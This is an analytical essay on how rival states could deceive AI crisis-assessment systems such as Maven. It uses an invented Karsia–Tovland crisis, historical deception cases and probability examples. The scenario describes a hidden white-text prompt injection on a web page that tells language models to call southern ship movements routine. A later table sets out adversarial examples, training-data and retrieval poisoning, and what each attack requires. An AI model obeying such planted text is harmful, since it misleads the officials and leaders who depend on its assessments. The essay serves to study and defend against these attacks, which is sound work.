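# Deceiving a Rival State's AI Crisis-Assessment Systems

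## How states use AI to assess a crisis, and how a rival could deceive it

Governments have long tried to infer a rival state's intentions from scattered evidence, while rivals have tried to mislead them. Over the past decade, armed forces have begun to use software for parts of this work. A *situation-assessment system* combines many sources (satellite images, intercepted radio traffic, news, reports from units) into a judgement of what is happening in a crisis and what may follow. AI models within the system serve as *machine analysts*, doing jobs that intelligence officers used to do, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, weighing one report against another or drafting the assessment. It is still unclear whether machine analysts are easier or harder to deceive than human intelligence staff, and how that difference would affect the risk that a crisis escalates.

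### An invented crisis

Suppose two countries, Karsia and Tovland, dispute an island off the southern end of their coasts. Karsia plans to seize it and wants Tovland's fleet to be somewhere else when it does. Karsian engineers set up a dozen inflatable missile launchers beside a railway in the far north, and a signals unit imitates the radio traffic of a missile brigade that is still in barracks. An account posing as a truck driver posts a computer-generated video of launchers on the northern highway. A year earlier, a Karsian institute published an online article claiming that the brigade goes north only before a strike. The article also contains an instruction for any language model reading the page to treat ship movements in the south as a routine exercise, written in white text on a white background so that people won't see it.

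Tovland's satellites photograph the decoys, and a recognition model labels them as launchers. A search tool retrieves the article. A language model then writes a one-page summary, which states with high confidence that Karsia is preparing a missile strike from the north and describes activity in the south as routine. The officer on duty has ten minutes to review it. She sees that an image, an intercept, a video and a background document all agree, and passes the page up. The prime minister sends the fleet north and puts Tovland's missiles on alert.

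All four pieces of evidence had the same author, and nobody in Tovland could tell that from the page.

### The chain from sensor to leader

In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph on military AI, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI spreads cognition across a network of people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. On that view, analysts need to examine the whole network, and a deceiver needs only one way into it, provided nobody later in the process catches the error.

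A state's AI systems first collect data from many sources. In 2024, the main American system, the Maven Smart System, drew on 179 distinct data sources at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS's industry contacts say the number is now much higher. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that military decision-support systems in general take in sensor reports, imagery and intelligence reports, as well as social media feeds, military chat channels and material straight from the internet.

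At this point, a deceiver can use planted signals or fabricated media. A *planted signal* is a real act, object, transmission or report that one side stages so that the other side's collectors will pick it up and misread it. *Fabricated media* are images, video, audio or text made or altered to show something that did not happen. The difference matters for defence because a check of *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from and what anyone has done to it since, might expose Karsia's video. The satellite photograph of the decoys would pass the same check, because it is a genuine photograph of objects that stood beside the railway.

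Next, computer-vision models search the images and mark what they find. In Maven, a yellow box appears around a possible target on the user's screen. This step is automated because there are too many images for people to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. A person may therefore never see an object that the model misses. A deceiver can try to cause such a miss with an *adversarial example*, an input altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, the deceiver might paint a pattern on a real launcher. *Data poisoning*, a slower method, corrupts the data on which a model trains, or the documents it looks up, so that its later outputs are wrong. The model's confidence score is a weak safeguard because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco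 note, image classifiers can assign wrong labels with high confidence.

Next, the system retrieves documents relevant to what it has found. Here too, there is more text than any staff could read. US defence officials put Maven's intake at about 6 million pages a day, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, which relays the trade paper Defense News. Karsia's article is the second kind of poison, which works without corrupting a model. It only has to be available when the search tool looks for background on the brigade.

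A language model then turns detections and documents into prose. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, has said that such models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, according to CSIS, which cites Katrina Manson's book on the project. At this step the deceiver can use *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. Even without an injection, summarizing can help the deceiver. Four items with one origin can look like four independent sources in a one-page summary, because the details that might have connected them are the first to be left out.

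The human reviewer is supposed to catch all this, but *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes that less likely. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant that would help a deceiver, in which officers who believe that the system "already cross-checks everything" may put less effort into checking for themselves.

One recent strike suggests how false data can get through a military's checks, although no enemy planted it. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports Central Command's preliminary finding that its maps still showed the site as part of a military base, and that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Accounts differ on how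 much the software was to blame. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Bloomberg reported that staff had relied too heavily on Maven, but the chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds Maven, called that account inaccurate, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. In all of these accounts, an outdated record passed every check between the database and the launch, and a record falsified by an enemy would have faced the same checks.

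The assessment finally reaches a leader as a page of text. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries most about this stage in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He warns that those who decide on nuclear use may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events, because the AI was part of a neighbouring intelligence or conventional system. A leader who does not know that AI wrote the summary has no reason to ask how someone might have fooled the AI.

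The access that a deceiver needs differs a good deal from one entry point to another.

| Form of deception | Where it enters | What the deceiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | Collection | Equipment, transmitters or a talkative agent, and some idea of when and where the rival looks. No access to the rival's computers |
| Fabricated media | Collection | For open sources, an account or outlet that the rival monitors. For a classified feed, a break-in or an insider |
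| Adversarial example | Recognition | Control over how its own equipment looks to the sensor. A copy of the rival's model, or a close substitute, helps |
| Poisoned training data | Recognition and summary, long before the crisis | A way to put material where the model's developer gathers data, or an insider at the developer or a supplier |
| Poisoned reference documents | Retrieval | A web page, report or database entry that the system searches |
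| Hidden instruction | Summary | Text that the model will read. No access to the model itself |

Several of these routes require no intrusion. Maven's language models run on classified networks, which makes it hard for an outsider to query or tamper with them, but a satellite can still photograph a decoy, and any web page the system imports can still contain planted text. How much open-web text reaches the American system is not public, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's list defines a type of software rather than recording what Maven contains. Secrecy does make deception harder, because Karsia cannot rehearse against Tovland's system and has to practise on a stand-in. It also may not find out whether the deception worked until the fleet moves or fails to move.

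### Forms of deception and forms of error

All deception combines hiding what is real, as with camouflage and radio silence, and showing what is false, as with decoys and forged messages. Karsia did both, using the hidden instruction to conceal the ships in the south and the decoys to suggest an attack from the north.

Deceptions also differ in the state of mind they are meant to produce. *Misleading deception* makes the target confident in one false account, as Karsia attempted. *Ambiguity-increasing deception* leaves the target unsure which of several accounts is true. Had Karsia put decoys at four points along the coast and spread a rumour about each, Tovland's staff might have spent the decisive day arguing. Ambiguity-increasing deception requires less of the deceiver, who need not know what the target already believes or build a coherent story. It also causes problems when software presents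 only a single best answer, because the reader doesn't learn how close the alternatives were.

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare two ways of wording the same AI output. One is a prediction that there is a 90% chance of an uprising. The other is a statement that in 90% of past cases where observers noted certain indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. They prefer the second because it leaves room for judgement. It also helps guard against deception, because it shows the reader which indicators the conclusion rests on, and therefore which ones a rival would have had to fake.

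Warning can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* reports an attack that is not coming, and a *missed warning* is the failure to report one that is. Any staff or system that requires less evidence before raising the alarm will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. A state about to attack wants a missed warning. A state that hopes to frighten its rival into concessions may want a false alarm, and so may a third party that wants the other two to fight. Karsia's plan needed both errors at once, a false alarm in the north and a missed warning in the south. The false alarm also put Tovland's missiles on alert, which Karsia may not have wanted.

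### Systems in use

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, at first to sort drone footage. The project led to the Maven Smart System, which runs on a platform from Palantir, a data-integration company. The system puts many feeds on one map, shows what the recognition models have found, suggests which unit could strike a target and lets the user order the strike. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that before such tools his people spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. In exercises, about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the targeting work of a cell that had needed about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

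The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

The war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest known test. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At the time, the system included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the attack. According to Klare, the combined system can generate target lists by category, rank them by importance, read damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

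The Pentagon says it no longer uses Claude in Maven. The defence secretary had ordered the department to phase out Anthropic's products the day before the war began, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than seven months later, in October 2026, an official confirmed that use had stopped, though people familiar with the matter said that Claude had still been in use for intelligence work the week before, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report. In the interview that Clubic covers, Palantir's technology chief names the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with Nvidia's openly downloadable Nemotron, though he is describing his own company's product. If he is right, a rival that had prepared material to mislead Claude now faces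 several other models, and can practise on its own copy of at least one.

Israel's systems are known mostly through journalism. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, groups the Lavender and Gospel programs used in the Gaza war with Maven, as systems that make recommendations and leave the decisions to people. For the Iran war, the Financial Times reported that Israel had built a bank of targets by combining footage from hacked traffic cameras in Tehran with billions of other data points. NPR repeats the claim in *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* but notes that it has not confirmed it.

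Chinese sources disclose research and procurement. MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* recounts a Reuters report on ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described building it on an early version of Meta's Llama model. Probasco and colleagues also cite a Chinese army call for a decision-making model at battalion and company level, and a private firm's "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". This evidence doesn't establish which systems a Chinese headquarters would use during a crisis.

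On Russia, the same paper offers only a hopeful statement from a 2023 bibliography of Russian thinking on AI and nuclear command. The statement credits AI with "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment" and with removing the human factor from political and military decisions. Probasco and colleagues object that no amount of data removes uncertainty about what an opponent will choose to do. A staff that believed AI could remove that uncertainty would be a good target for misleading deception, but one quotation is weak evidence that any Russian staff believes this.

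### Targeting tools and advice to leaders

Nearly everything in the public record about these systems concerns targeting. Evidence of what they contribute to a head of government's view of a rival is fragmentary. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) lists the synthesis of intelligence among the uses of AI in the Iran war. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's reporting, says the technology helped to prepare one-page reports for superiors but does not specify how senior they were. Probasco and colleagues include early warning of preparations for war in a table of uses that officials and companies have proposed for AI, only some of which existed at the time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imagine a system that alerts a regional commander to unusual adversary behaviour and suggests how to deter it, but they leave decisions at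 higher levels to a later paper.

In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought it "all but certain" that AI would influence them indirectly through neighbouring systems. Rules do not yet adequately cover that influence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks options.

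Evidence about how well AI identifies targets applies only partly to crisis assessment. Whether an object is a missile launcher has a definite answer, developers can collect thousands of labelled examples, and a strike or a second sensor soon shows whether the identification was correct. Judging whether Karsia is about to attack is different, and *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published in April 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives two reasons. Data about war are scarce, so a model has little to learn from, and traditional intelligence methods that draw on more context can be more useful. An enemy's actions are also uncertain in a way that better data cannot resolve. The paper lists deception and uneven sensor coverage among the things that skew the data such systems receive. A tool can therefore have an excellent record of finding launchers while nobody knows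 how well it judges an enemy's intentions.

### What "easier to deceive" would have to mean

A comparison between machines and people needs a measure, and at least four are relevant.

The obvious measure of a deception is its success rate, which has to exclude mistakes that the analyst would have made anyway. Suppose a test runs the same set of crises with and without the deception, and the analyst misjudges a share E₁ of them with it and E₀ without it. The deception's effect is E₁ − E₀. If a machine misjudges 40% of crises with the deception and 30% without it, the effect is 10 percentage points. If a human staff's error rate rises from 10% to 35%, the effect is 25 points, although the staff is wrong less often than the machine in both conditions. For misleading deception, the count should include only errors in the direction that the deceiver intended.

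Deploying a dozen decoys and a signals unit takes money and weeks of work, while writing a paragraph of hidden text takes almost no money or time, so a deceiver can make many such attempts. If each of ten attempts has a 10% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. They may well not be independent, since if one version of a trick fails on a model, close variants may fail too. A trick that works on one copy of a model should also work on every other copy, whereas a deceiver has to win over each human staff separately.

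Errors caused by deception also differ in severity. Mistaking a decoy for a launcher matters little if the assessment is still "possible exercise", but it is grave if the assessment becomes "attack within hours". An average over many trials can hide this difference, because two analysts may fall for the same share of deceptions while one makes nearly all the mistakes that could start a war.

The last is the chance of detection, and its effect depends on when detection happens. If Tovland sees through the decoys before the fleet sails, Karsia loses its surprise and reveals that it wants Tovland to look north. If Tovland finds out two days later, the discovery helps it only in the next crisis. A deceiver who expects exposure will try less often, so a system that keeps good records of where its information came from could discourage deception even if it is no better than a human staff at resisting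 any one attempt.

Whichever measure a researcher picks, the result also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its human reviewer. Suppose a model accepts a false story in 60% of trials and a reviewer stops half of the resulting false reports. Then 30% reach the leader, compared with 35% for the hypothetical human staff above. The model is easier to fool than that staff when tested alone, but slightly harder to fool when tested with its reviewer. This assumes the reviewer stops half of the false reports. A reviewer who examines the evidence before reading the model's report might do that, but one who has just read a fluent page marked "confidence high" might stop far fewer.

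## The record of deceived human intelligence staffs

The 35% error rate for a human staff is invented, and no archive holds a real figure to replace it. Historians have studied individual deceptions closely, and a few researchers have tried to count them. In four of the best-known cases, from 1941, 1944, 1962 and 1973, the victim's staff had some true evidence of what the rival was doing but gave it too little weight, though in 1962 aerial photographs corrected the mistake in time.

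### The Soviet Union in 1941

By June 1941 Germany had moved about three million soldiers towards the Soviet border. German planners could not hide a force of that size, so they spread the story that the troops were there to prepare for an invasion of Britain out of reach of British bombers. They also spread rumours that Hitler would make demands of Stalin before using force, which implied that Stalin would have time to negotiate.

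Both stories fit Stalin's existing beliefs that Hitler would not open a second front while Britain was still fighting and that Britain wanted to drag the Soviet Union into the war. When Churchill sent a warning in April, Stalin could attribute it to British self-interest. Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, reported German invasion plans in March but added that talk of imminent war was probably British or German disinformation. Stalin had had several of Golikov's predecessors shot, so Golikov had a strong reason to reach the conclusion Stalin wanted. When a Soviet source in the German air ministry reported on 17 June that preparations were complete, Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report.

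Hitler's delays also helped the deception. He had ordered his forces to be ready by 15 May but attacked on 22 June, so some warnings named dates that passed without an attack. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a survey of surprise in war, lists the invasion among at least five cases in which a correct warning looked false because the attacker had postponed. Several excellent sources, including Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, lost credibility this way shortly before they sent their final, accurate warnings.

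Whaley began studying the German invasion of the Soviet Union expecting to confirm Roberta Wohlstetter's well-known account of Pearl Harbor, in which true signals got lost among irrelevant noise. He concluded that deception explained the Soviet failure better. An analyst who faces only noise can look for the items that agree with one another and discard the rest. If a deceiver has planted some of the items, this method keeps them, because the deceiver has made sure that they agree. Whaley therefore warned that an analyst who thinks only in terms of signals and noise invites manipulation.

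### Germany in 1944

In the spring of 1944 the German high command knew that an Allied landing in France was coming but not where. Operation Fortitude, run largely by British officers, aimed to keep German attention on the Pas-de-Calais, the French coast nearest to England. The planners invented an American army group in south-east England under General Patton and supported the fiction with dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and reports from double agents working for Britain. A second part of the plan simulated a threat to Norway.

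Hitler and most of his senior advisers already considered Calais the most likely place for an Allied landing, since it offered the shortest crossing and a direct road to Germany. The Allies knew this from decrypted German messages, so they could choose a story the Germans were ready to believe and check whether it was working.

The landing in Normandy on 6 June might have ended the deception. Within days German troops had also captured American orders that showed how large the operation there was meant to be. But the planners had prepared for this, and on 9 June the double agent Juan Pujol García, whom the British called Garbo, reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would still come at Calais. His German controllers trusted him because he had given them true information before, some of it timed to arrive too late to be useful. Germany kept strong forces near Calais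 for weeks.

How much of this was a failure of analysis is debatable. British intelligence controlled virtually every German agent in Britain, and German reconnaissance aircraft struggled to fly over southern England, so a better staff with the same sources might well have reached the same conclusion. Some historians also give Fortitude less credit because the German army had its own reasons to keep troops on the most exposed part of the coast.

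### Israel in 1973

On 5 October 1973, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israel's airfields and cities, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this theory "the Concept". It rested partly on genuine information from a well-placed Egyptian, and it was correct until late 1972, when President Sadat decided to go to war without those weapons.

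Egypt disguised its build-up along the Suez Canal as an autumn exercise of a kind it held regularly. It had called up reservists and sent them home several times that year, and released some two days before the attack. The press reported that officers could apply for leave to make a pilgrimage to Mecca.

Israel had considerable evidence against this theory. King Hussein of Jordan warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, on 25 September. Aerial photographs showed an unusually large Egyptian force at the canal, and the Soviet Union began flying out its advisers' families. In the first days of October Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was a cover for war. His superior did not pass them on. The analysts could fit each item into the theory, since a large exercise also requires troops, ammunition and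 bridging equipment.

In May the army had taken costly precautions against an Egyptian attack that the head of military intelligence considered unlikely. No attack came, which made scepticism seem wise. Whaley had found some evidence of this effect in earlier wars. False alerts preceded 17 of the 102 surprises in his collection and 3 of the 61 operations without surprise, though he called the data crude.

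American analysts had made a similar mistake about Czechoslovakia five years before. *Deception*, a paper by Davis and Grabo for a 1972 seminar of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes how the Soviet Union announced exercises in Eastern Europe to cover its preparations to invade. Both worked at the National Indications Center, the small American office responsible for warning of attack. They point out that such announcements had been accurate for years, so many analysts reported these more or less at face value. Even after the invasion, some reviews discussed the exercises as if they had happened and described their scenarios using details from the Soviet press.

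### The United States in 1962

The Soviet deception about deploying nuclear missiles to Cuba succeeded for weeks and then collapsed. Soviet officials assured the American government, in public and in private, that they were sending only defensive weapons. Davis and Grabo say the plan relied on two measures, false statements and strict secrecy about the cargoes. They call it a masterpiece of security in which no specific information leaked about what was below deck. They also argue that the denials were persuasive because the Soviet government seldom lied directly to an American president.

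The American intelligence agencies had their own reasons to believe the denials. In a joint estimate on 19 September, they judged a deployment of nuclear missiles unlikely, mainly because the Soviet Union had never based such missiles abroad and would be taking a great risk. Cuban refugees reported large missiles, but refugees had been making similar reports since before any had arrived, and many had probably seen anti-aircraft missiles. Analysts therefore discounted the true reports along with the false ones. The CIA's director, John McCone, dissented, asking why Moscow would install so many anti-aircraft missiles on the island unless it had something important to protect.

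On 14 October 1962 a U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba. Photo interpreters recognised medium-range missiles, with help from technical manuals that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer, had passed to the West. The photographs were an index, evidence that is hard to fake because it is tied to what the sender can do, and no Soviet assurance could outweigh them.

U-2 photographs exposed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba partly because crews had laid them out in a familiar pattern and camouflaged them poorly, so the case does not show that photographs are safe from deception. Davis and Grabo saw little active military deception in the operation and expected much more if Moscow ever prepared to attack NATO. The discovery also came late, because fear of losing an aircraft had kept the U-2s away from western Cuba for more than a month.

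### Whaley's count

These cases are famous partly because the deceptions mattered so much, so they cannot show how often deception works. Whaley's collection is the best-known attempt to find out. He searched histories and memoirs for every war, campaign or major battle between 1914 and 1968 that opened with strategic surprise or strategic deception, and found 68. He added 47 selected tactical examples and 53 battles chosen because they involved neither surprise nor deception.

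| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples | Contrast battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, followed by surprise | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Deception, no surprise | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 53 |

Attackers tried deception in 57 of Whaley's 68 strategic cases, and surprise followed in 50 of those 57, or 88%. Secrecy achieved much less. The victim received some warning in every case, and Whaley attributed at most 4 of the 61 strategic surprises mainly to the attacker's security. Experience in deception gave little protection against it. The British were the most accomplished deceivers of the Second World War, yet Hitler's rather flimsy pretence that he still meant to invade Britain fooled them for more than a year after he had given up the plan.

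The 88% figure probably overstates how often deception works. Whaley defined deception by the attacker's intention and surprise by the victim's failure to predict, so neither definition depended on the other, but his search for deception came to depend partly on reports of surprise. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalls that only six of his cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. He was therefore less likely to notice a failed deception in a battle without surprise.

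Failed deceptions also leave fewer traces. If the enemy never sees a decoy, or sees it and ignores it, neither side has much reason to write about it. Nobody knows how many failed strategic deceptions historians overlooked in the same period. If they overlooked 25, the success rate would fall from 50 in 57 (88%) to 50 in 82 (61%). If they overlooked 50, it would fall to 47%.

Comparisons with the contrast battles are weaker still, because the result depends on how many battles without surprise the researcher includes. A summary printed with Davis and Grabo's paper quotes Whaley as saying that deception planning makes the chances of surprise eight times better. Combining the 53 contrast battles with the strategic cases gives 11 surprises in 64 operations without deception, or 17%, which makes surprise look about five times as likely with deception. Adding another 53 battles of the same kind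 would cut that share to 9% and raise the ratio above nine. Whaley knew that his cases were not a statistical sample and told readers to be "most cautious" in extending his numbers to other cases.

The collection is also a limited guide to crisis assessment because it includes only military operations that took place. It provides almost no evidence of how often staffs raised an alarm over an attack that was never coming, or correctly concluded that a rival was bluffing. Controlled experiments on analysts and on lie detection can measure both false alarms and misses, but in much simpler settings.

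The human record also comes from a period when deception was irregular. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, note that commanders often hesitated to commit resources to deception plans with uncertain returns, and that even the British planners of the Second World War worked unsystematically. Staffs that did badly against occasional, hand-made deceptions could do worse against a rival that deceives constantly.

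### Why planted evidence persuades

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, gave the most influential psychological explanation of these failures. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, drawing on research in cognitive psychology. The chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* describes several habits that a deceiver can exploit.

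People give too much weight to vivid, concrete information and too little to statistics, so an agent's eyewitness story about Patton's army can count for more than a calculation of how many divisions the Allies could have trained and shipped. People also seldom ask what evidence is missing. A real army group should leave traces that a deceiver may not have bothered to fake, and a staff that never lists those traces will not notice their absence.

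Heuer's next point, which bears directly on automated summaries, is that analysts are very sensitive to whether their evidence is consistent but much less sensitive to whether it is reliable. Several reports that agree feel like strong support, even when they all come from one unreliable source, as with Karsia's four planted items. Finally, an impression can survive after the evidence for it has been discredited, as it did among the analysts who went on describing the Soviet exercises of 1968.

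Heuer's earlier article, *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), applied this psychology to deception. He argued that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. Leaks need not ruin such a plan, because the target tends to interpret contrary evidence to fit the existing belief. The Israeli analysts did this when they read preparations for war as preparations for an exercise.

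A closely related rule, which American deception planners call Magruder's principle, is that it is generally easier to induce an opponent to keep a belief than to change it. The rule is named after John B. Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In 1862 he marched a small force back and forth at Yorktown to make it look large to an opponent who already tended to overestimate Confederate numbers. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) reports that NATO's deception doctrine advises planners to reinforce existing beliefs for the same reason. It also cites an older finding that little scientific research on military deception exists.

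Part of Magruder's principle follows from ordinary probability, so it applies even to a perfectly logical analyst. Suppose a staff thinks a landing at Calais is nine times as likely as one in Normandy. It then receives a planted report pointing to Calais, and it considers such a report four times as likely to appear if Calais is the real target. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, so the staff is now 97% sure of Calais. An equally convincing report pointing to Normandy would have reduced the odds only to 9 to 4, leaving the staff 69% sure of Calais.

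The staff's mistake is the factor of four. If the Allies would plant the same report wherever they meant to land, the report is equally likely for either landing site, and the odds should stay at 9 to 1. Asking how easily a rival could have produced each piece of evidence is therefore a more important defense against deception than having no expectations. Heuer's account predicts that people will ask this least often about reports that confirm what they already think.

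### Distortion without an enemy

The Soviet programme RYAN shows that an intelligence service can mislead itself in much the same way. The KGB launched it in 1981 to detect Western preparations for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to watch long lists of indicators, such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual activity at blood banks. The KGB also used a computer model that combined thousands of weighted measures of Soviet and American strength. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters then took the reports as confirmation of its fears. The KGB's own officers, rather than a rival, had distorted the evidence, and a computer could not correct for that without information about how the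 reports came to be written. It is still disputed how close the resulting fear brought the two sides to war in 1983.

### What a machine might lack

Some of these failures came from pressures that do not affect software. A program has no career to protect, so it would not shade a report for Golikov's reasons. It does not get tired on the fourth night of a crisis, and a false alarm in May need not make it more cautious about raising another in October. The people who build and use the system can undo these advantages, for example if developers adjust a model until its assessments please their superiors.

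A situation-assessment system could also keep the full record of every past crisis at hand, including the warnings that analysts had rejected. Davis and Grabo complained that few American analysts had worked on more than one serious warning crisis, and that almost none had learned from the crises their colleagues had handled. Their centre had nine analysts, and they thought the average analyst "almost totally unprepared" to deal with deception.

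Whaley also noticed that when analysts identified a dummy tank or a false airfield, they corrected their map of real forces and then forgot about the fake. He found no case in which anyone mapped the fakes separately, although their pattern might have shown where the enemy wanted attention to go. A computer could easily make such a map, provided that it could recognise the fakes and someone asked for the map.

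Preconception seems to be the weakness a machine is least likely to escape. Geist and Blumenthal stress that every method of combining sources is limited by its built-in assumptions. The Israeli Concept could have been written into a program as a rule, or learned by a model from years of quiet along the canal. Software would then have applied it more consistently than the Israeli analysts did, with no equivalent of the lieutenant who objected.

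In both 1962 and 1973, people objected to the prevailing assessment. McCone inferred a purpose from an odd fact, against the judgement of his own agency. American officials then sent an aircraft to look, which settled a question that the existing reports could not. A system that only summarises incoming material cannot seek new evidence in this way, though designers could let it request new collection. Siman-Tov's dissent was also correct, but his superior suppressed it. After the war Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Ten copies of one model can be told to do the same, but they may miss the same things that the assessment missed.

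## Theory: what changes when the analyst is a machine

In 1962 the American government had Soviet assurances about Cuba and then a photograph of a missile site, and it was right to trust the photograph more. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained this difference in general terms in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an academic profile, he distinguished *signals* of intention, which a state can send with little effort, from *indices*, which are too difficult to fake or too closely tied to the state's actual characteristics.

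### Signals and indices

A diplomatic note promising peace is a signal. A state is about as likely to send one whether or not it plans to attack, so a careful reader gives it little weight. Moving field hospitals to a border is closer to an index. An army needs them for an attack, and a state with no such plan has little reason to pay to move them, so the move is much more likely if the state plans to attack.

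However, an index is only evidence that the observer *believes* is hard to fake, and Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices. Suppose Tovland's analysts think that if Karsia means to attack, a threatening speech is twice as likely and field hospitals at the border are 50 times as likely. A speech made for show then doubles their estimated odds of an attack, while empty hospital tents multiply those odds by 50. The analysts also have less reason to check the tents, since they assume that nobody would fake a hospital. A deceiver therefore gains most from faking whatever the target treats as an index, as long as the fake costs less than the real thing.

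Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests affect which indicators an observer finds credible. She therefore expects a state's leaders and its intelligence services to rely on different ones. Anyone who wants to deceive a human staff has to find out which indicators that particular staff trusts.

How a trained model weighs evidence depends largely on its training data. The model gives weight to whatever preceded past mobilisations, which may include things that were easy to fake. If bread deliveries to barracks rose before each of Karsia's earlier deployments, a model might treat a rise in deliveries as strong evidence of another. The pattern held because nobody had a reason to order bread for show. Once Karsia learns that Tovland's system tracks these deliveries, it can order extra bread for far less than it would cost to move a brigade.

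Tangredi (2021), a retired US Navy captain, gives an everyday example in *Sun Tzu Versus AI*. A shopper who has never played tennis clicks on rackets and balls at an online store, and the store's software profiles the shopper as a tennis player. A sensor that could detect the shopper stepping onto a court would be much harder to fool. Tangredi concludes that armed forces should spend at least as much on sensors as on AI. He also argues that commercial AI works only if the people supplying its data are honest, because a marketing system would be useless if customers routinely lied about what they wanted. Software built on that assumption has no protection against a rival that deliberately feeds it false data.

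### Three reports that agree

A short calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose Tovland's staff puts the chance that Karsia will attack this week at 2%. The staff is watching for a kind of report, such as an intercepted order to issue live ammunition, that appears with probability 0.5 if an attack is coming and 0.05 if it isn't.

Such evidence is easiest to combine using odds, the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. The odds start at 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. One report is ten times as likely if an attack is coming (0.5/0.05), so it multiplies the odds by ten. They become 10 to 49, a 17% chance. If three reports arrive and the staff treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by ten three times. They become 1,000 to 49, or about a 95% chance.

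Independence here means that, whatever Karsia is planning, the arrival of one report doesn't make the next more likely. Now suppose all three reports come through a single channel, such as one tapped telephone exchange, and there is a 20% chance that Karsia controls it. If Karsia does control it, all three reports appear whether or not an attack is coming. Otherwise, they appear with the original probabilities.

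| Evidence | Probability if an attack is coming | Probability if no attack is coming | Ratio | Resulting odds and chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 49, about 5% |
| Three reports | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.30 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.2001 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 49, about 3% |

Three agreeing reports now leave the staff less worried than one report would. A channel controlled by Karsia would always produce all three, while an honest channel would do so only one time in eight before a real attack and one time in 8,000 otherwise. Agreement is therefore strong evidence that Karsia controls the channel. The chance of this rises from 20% to 81% after one report and to 99% after three. Reports from a controlled channel carry no information about whether an attack is coming, so the estimated chance of an attack falls back towards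 its initial 2%.

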